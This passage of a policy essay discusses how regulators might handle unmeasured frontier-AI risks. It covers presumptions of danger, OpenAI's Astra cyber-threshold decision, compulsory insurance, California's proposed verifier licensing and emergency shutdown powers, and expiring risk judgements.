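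The protections included more than 100 security controls against theft and AI classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Earlier that year, Anthropic's researchers had reported that a version of the classifiers cut the success rate of automated attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. That version also raised computing costs by about 24 per cent and the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. These figures give some idea of the drawbacks of this kind of precaution, but not of how much harm it prevented.

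OpenAI took a similar approach to biology in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability without definitive evidence. It later extended this approach to cybersecurity, writing that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" the High level. That level covers models that can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins that have real-world effects.

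The next level up is "Critical". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra was Critical. The finding was preliminary and not yet a classification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the preliminary evidence and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training.

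After more tests, OpenAI decided on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out", it started strengthening its protections 25 days before it was confident the model needed them.

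That supports the approach, but it is only one case. To know how often such alarms are false, a regulator would need a record of every model that a company presumed dangerous and of what later evidence showed about each.

Even when a developer confirms a dangerous capability, it still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI believed that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*. It restricted access to the model's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned of false alarms, in which the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The precautions could therefore burden customers, and the public still had to rely on OpenAI's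 own estimate of how well the safeguards worked.

A voluntary precaution also lasts only as long as the company keeps its policy. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published risk reports and safety roadmaps, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The concern behind this exception is reasonable, since a pause by a careful company may only help a less careful one. But the exception makes Anthropic's response to an unmeasured risk depend partly on how close its rivals are, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. A law binding every developer would largely remove the reason for the exception, at least among companies subject to it.

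### Whether to presume that a model is dangerous

A regulator could turn this voluntary practice into a legal presumption, so that a developer has to treat its model as above a threshold until it shows otherwise. The best argument for doing so is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose strong safeguards would cost a developer and its customers $200 million, and would prevent harm averaging $20 billion if the model turned out to be dangerous. They are worthwhile if the chance of danger is more than:

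$200 million/$20 billion = 1 per cent

A developer that reports no evidence of danger hasn't shown that the chance of harm is below 1 per cent, especially if its tests are weak.

The developer can also usually produce the missing evidence more cheaply than anyone else, because it controls the model. Behrens and Özcan found that companies in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries must demonstrate that their products are suitably safe. Even if a presumption is wrong about this year's model, the company will probably need the safeguards soon, because new models tend to be more capable than old ones.

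Critics reply that restrictions are dangerous too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that precaution can't guide a decision by itself, because there are risks on every side. A model that helps attackers find software flaws also helps defenders find them, and withholding it leaves those flaws open for longer. Supporters can partly meet this objection by attaching moderate protections, instead of a ban, to the presumption of danger. For example, a developer could give vetted defenders full access and limit everyone else's. This doesn't work for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't recall it or control who uses it, so presuming that such a model is dangerous comes close to banning its publication.

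Another objection is that a developer can't prove that nobody will ever find a dangerous use, no matter how many trials turn up none. A drug company also faces a presumption against its product, but it can run a trial that regulators have agreed to accept. An AI standard would likewise have to state in advance what evidence is enough. That evidence could be that independent testers, using the best available tools on a model with its safeguards removed, failed at a step that every known route to the harm requires.

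Weak models could pass that kind of test, but the strongest ones would not. The presumption would permanently require strong safeguards for those models, whatever the developer did. That may be the right policy, but the regulator should defend it as a rule for highly capable models and not pretend that better evidence would lift it.

Critics also worry that developers would stop testing, since a company that must apply the same safeguards whatever it finds may see little reason to continue. But applying restrictions only when someone finds evidence of danger creates a worse incentive, because a developer then does best by not finding any. A standard can reduce the problem by presuming that the model is at one level and requiring tests for the next. OpenAI was already planning for models at the High level when its tests of Astra pointed to Critical, which it would have missed if it had treated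 the High presumption as a reason to stop testing.

On balance, the case for a presumption is good when the protections are affordable and reversible and the developer has a realistic way to rebut it. The case for using one to stop a model completely is much weaker.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats doubts about capabilities differently from doubts about safeguards. It bases its standards on what models can do and how companies behave, "not hypothetical or supposed capabilities", so it wouldn't presume a capability without evidence. But if there is a dispute over whether a protection is adequate, the proposal says the developer should halt further development or deployment until someone resolves it. This demanding requirement would need rules on who can raise a dispute and how long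 they have to support it, because otherwise one overcautious examiner could hold up a model for months.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could also leave the risk estimate to insurers by requiring developers to insure against the harm their models cause. AI Frontiers proposes this as an alternative to verifiers that developers choose and pay, because insurers would have to pay claims from their own capital if they underestimated the risk. A verifier keeps its fee even if it wrongly passes a model.

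Insurers can demand precautions as well as charge for risk. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured. Compulsory insurance would also strengthen legal liability, which works poorly on its own when the damage could exceed everything a company owns.

But a law can't make insurers sell policies. The AI policies described earlier pay out at most about $50 million, and nobody sells the billions in cover that the largest developers want. A law requiring $10 billion of cover could amount to a ban that no legislature had openly chosen. If it required only $50 million, insurers would still have no stake in preventing the largest disasters.

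American nuclear law avoids part of this problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, each reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator contributes afterwards up to a fixed amount, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. But the Act also limits what the industry has to pay and leaves Congress to decide what to do about damage beyond that, so the public still bears the cost of the very worst accidents.

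Insurers may not be good at reducing risk either. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often have less ability and less incentive to improve their customers' safety than supporters of regulation through insurance assume. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay the first part of each loss, but that works only for losses the customer can afford.

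In 2024, Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, proposed a different way to charge for uninsurable disasters. A court would award extra damages when a smaller accident revealed that a developer had taken a much larger risk. Suppose a model causes $10 million of harm, and the same conduct had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that larger risk is $1 billion, which the court could add to the $10 million. The developer would pay while it still had money and victims could still sue.

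This gives a developer a reason to care about catastrophes beyond its insurance limit, but the court needs an estimate of the probability. If it used 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the extra damages would be $10 million. The court would therefore face the same measurement problem, and each side would hire its own experts. Compulsory insurance is a sensible way to pay for ordinary accidents and build up a record of losses, but for catastrophic risks it can't replace a rule about what developers must do before release.

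### California's November recommendations

California's expert group had to report on several of these questions by 16 November 2026. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes mandatory standards for safety, security and transparency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give the state their unredacted findings. Under SB 813, by contrast, verifiers propose their own metrics and no developer has to hire one.

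Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state could revoke a verifier's licence for lacking independence or expertise, and that officials might assign verifiers to developers. Developers would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents instead of 15 days. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes an 85-page plan that aims to ensure that audits assess risk accurately and are not "regulatory theater".

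None of these accounts describes a rule for what a verifier should conclude when it can't measure a risk. The state could add one to the baseline standards, or to the criteria for designating verifiers under SB 813. Governor Newsom's September order moved the deadline for those criteria forward to 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

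The best-known recommendation is an emergency shutdown power, which would let officials order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger passed and investigate afterwards. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a similar federal power, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

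It is reasonable to make the government justify switching off a product overnight. But an official who can't measure a risk will rarely have compelling evidence that it is imminent, so these powers mainly apply to dangers that are already visible. California's proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input, could apply earlier. The state could limit a worrying activity without first proving that a particular model was about to cause harm.

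California's recommendations aren't binding. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

California's AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed with SB 813, allows only registered auditors to conduct covered AI audits from January 2029. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A regulator could use those records to check which auditors' judgements had proved correct, provided the reports contained predictions specific enough to compare with events.

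### Making better evidence worth having

A default rule also affects whether anyone tries to measure the risk. Suppose a restriction on a model's release would cost the developer $100 million, and a $20 million study has a 30 per cent chance of showing that the model is safe enough to release without it. Under a presumption of danger, the study has an expected saving of $30 million (0.30 × $100 million), so the developer should pay for it. If the developer could instead disclose that the risk is unmeasured and release the model without the restriction, the study would bring it no benefit and might reveal a problem.

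A standard can set an expiry date on judgements about a risk, so that a weak one does not become permanent. Under the Code, signatories must review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think a framework no longer works, such as a serious incident or a near miss. Their reports must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the case for a model would no longer hold. A capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, so three or six months would be more suitable for a risk assessed mainly by judgement.

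The expiry has to be automatic. The US Food and Drug Administration sometimes approves drugs early on indirect evidence if the company promises a further trial. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. The follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. If the approval had been set to lapse without a successful trial, the delay would have hurt the company instead of patients.

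An expiry date does little good if nobody develops a better test in the meantime. Each developer may wait for another to pay, because a good test for one company's models would work for everyone's. A shared levy would solve this. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to fund and accredit evaluations. California's expert group recommends a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. A state could use a similar surcharge to fund missing tests, and charge developers more the more their estimates rely on assumptions that no outside data support.

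A standard should also specify what happens when a new test becomes available or an old one proves unreliable. When a reliable test becomes available, developers should have to run it within a fixed time, including on models they have already released. When a test proves unreliable, developers should immediately treat any estimate that relied on it as a documented judgement, with a wider safety margin. Without the wider margin, developers would have a reason to declare a test broken. A developer that thought a test was unfairly harsh could still argue for a replacement, but it would have to use the wider margin until the regulator accepted one.

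Regulators must be able to relax a rule as well as tighten it. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes standards whose safety margins can never fall once set, although the technical requirements could change as the science improves. This would stop companies from weakening their commitments under competitive pressure, as they can with voluntary policies. But it would also keep a margin that a regulator had set too high because it lacked a test. A regulator that knows it can never reduce a margin may be reluctant to set a cautious one. The proposal's nine-year expiry date lets Congress reconsider the whole system, but nine years is too long to wait to correct one bad margin. A better rule would let the regulator reduce a margin only when a validated test shows that the uncertainty it covered has shrunk.
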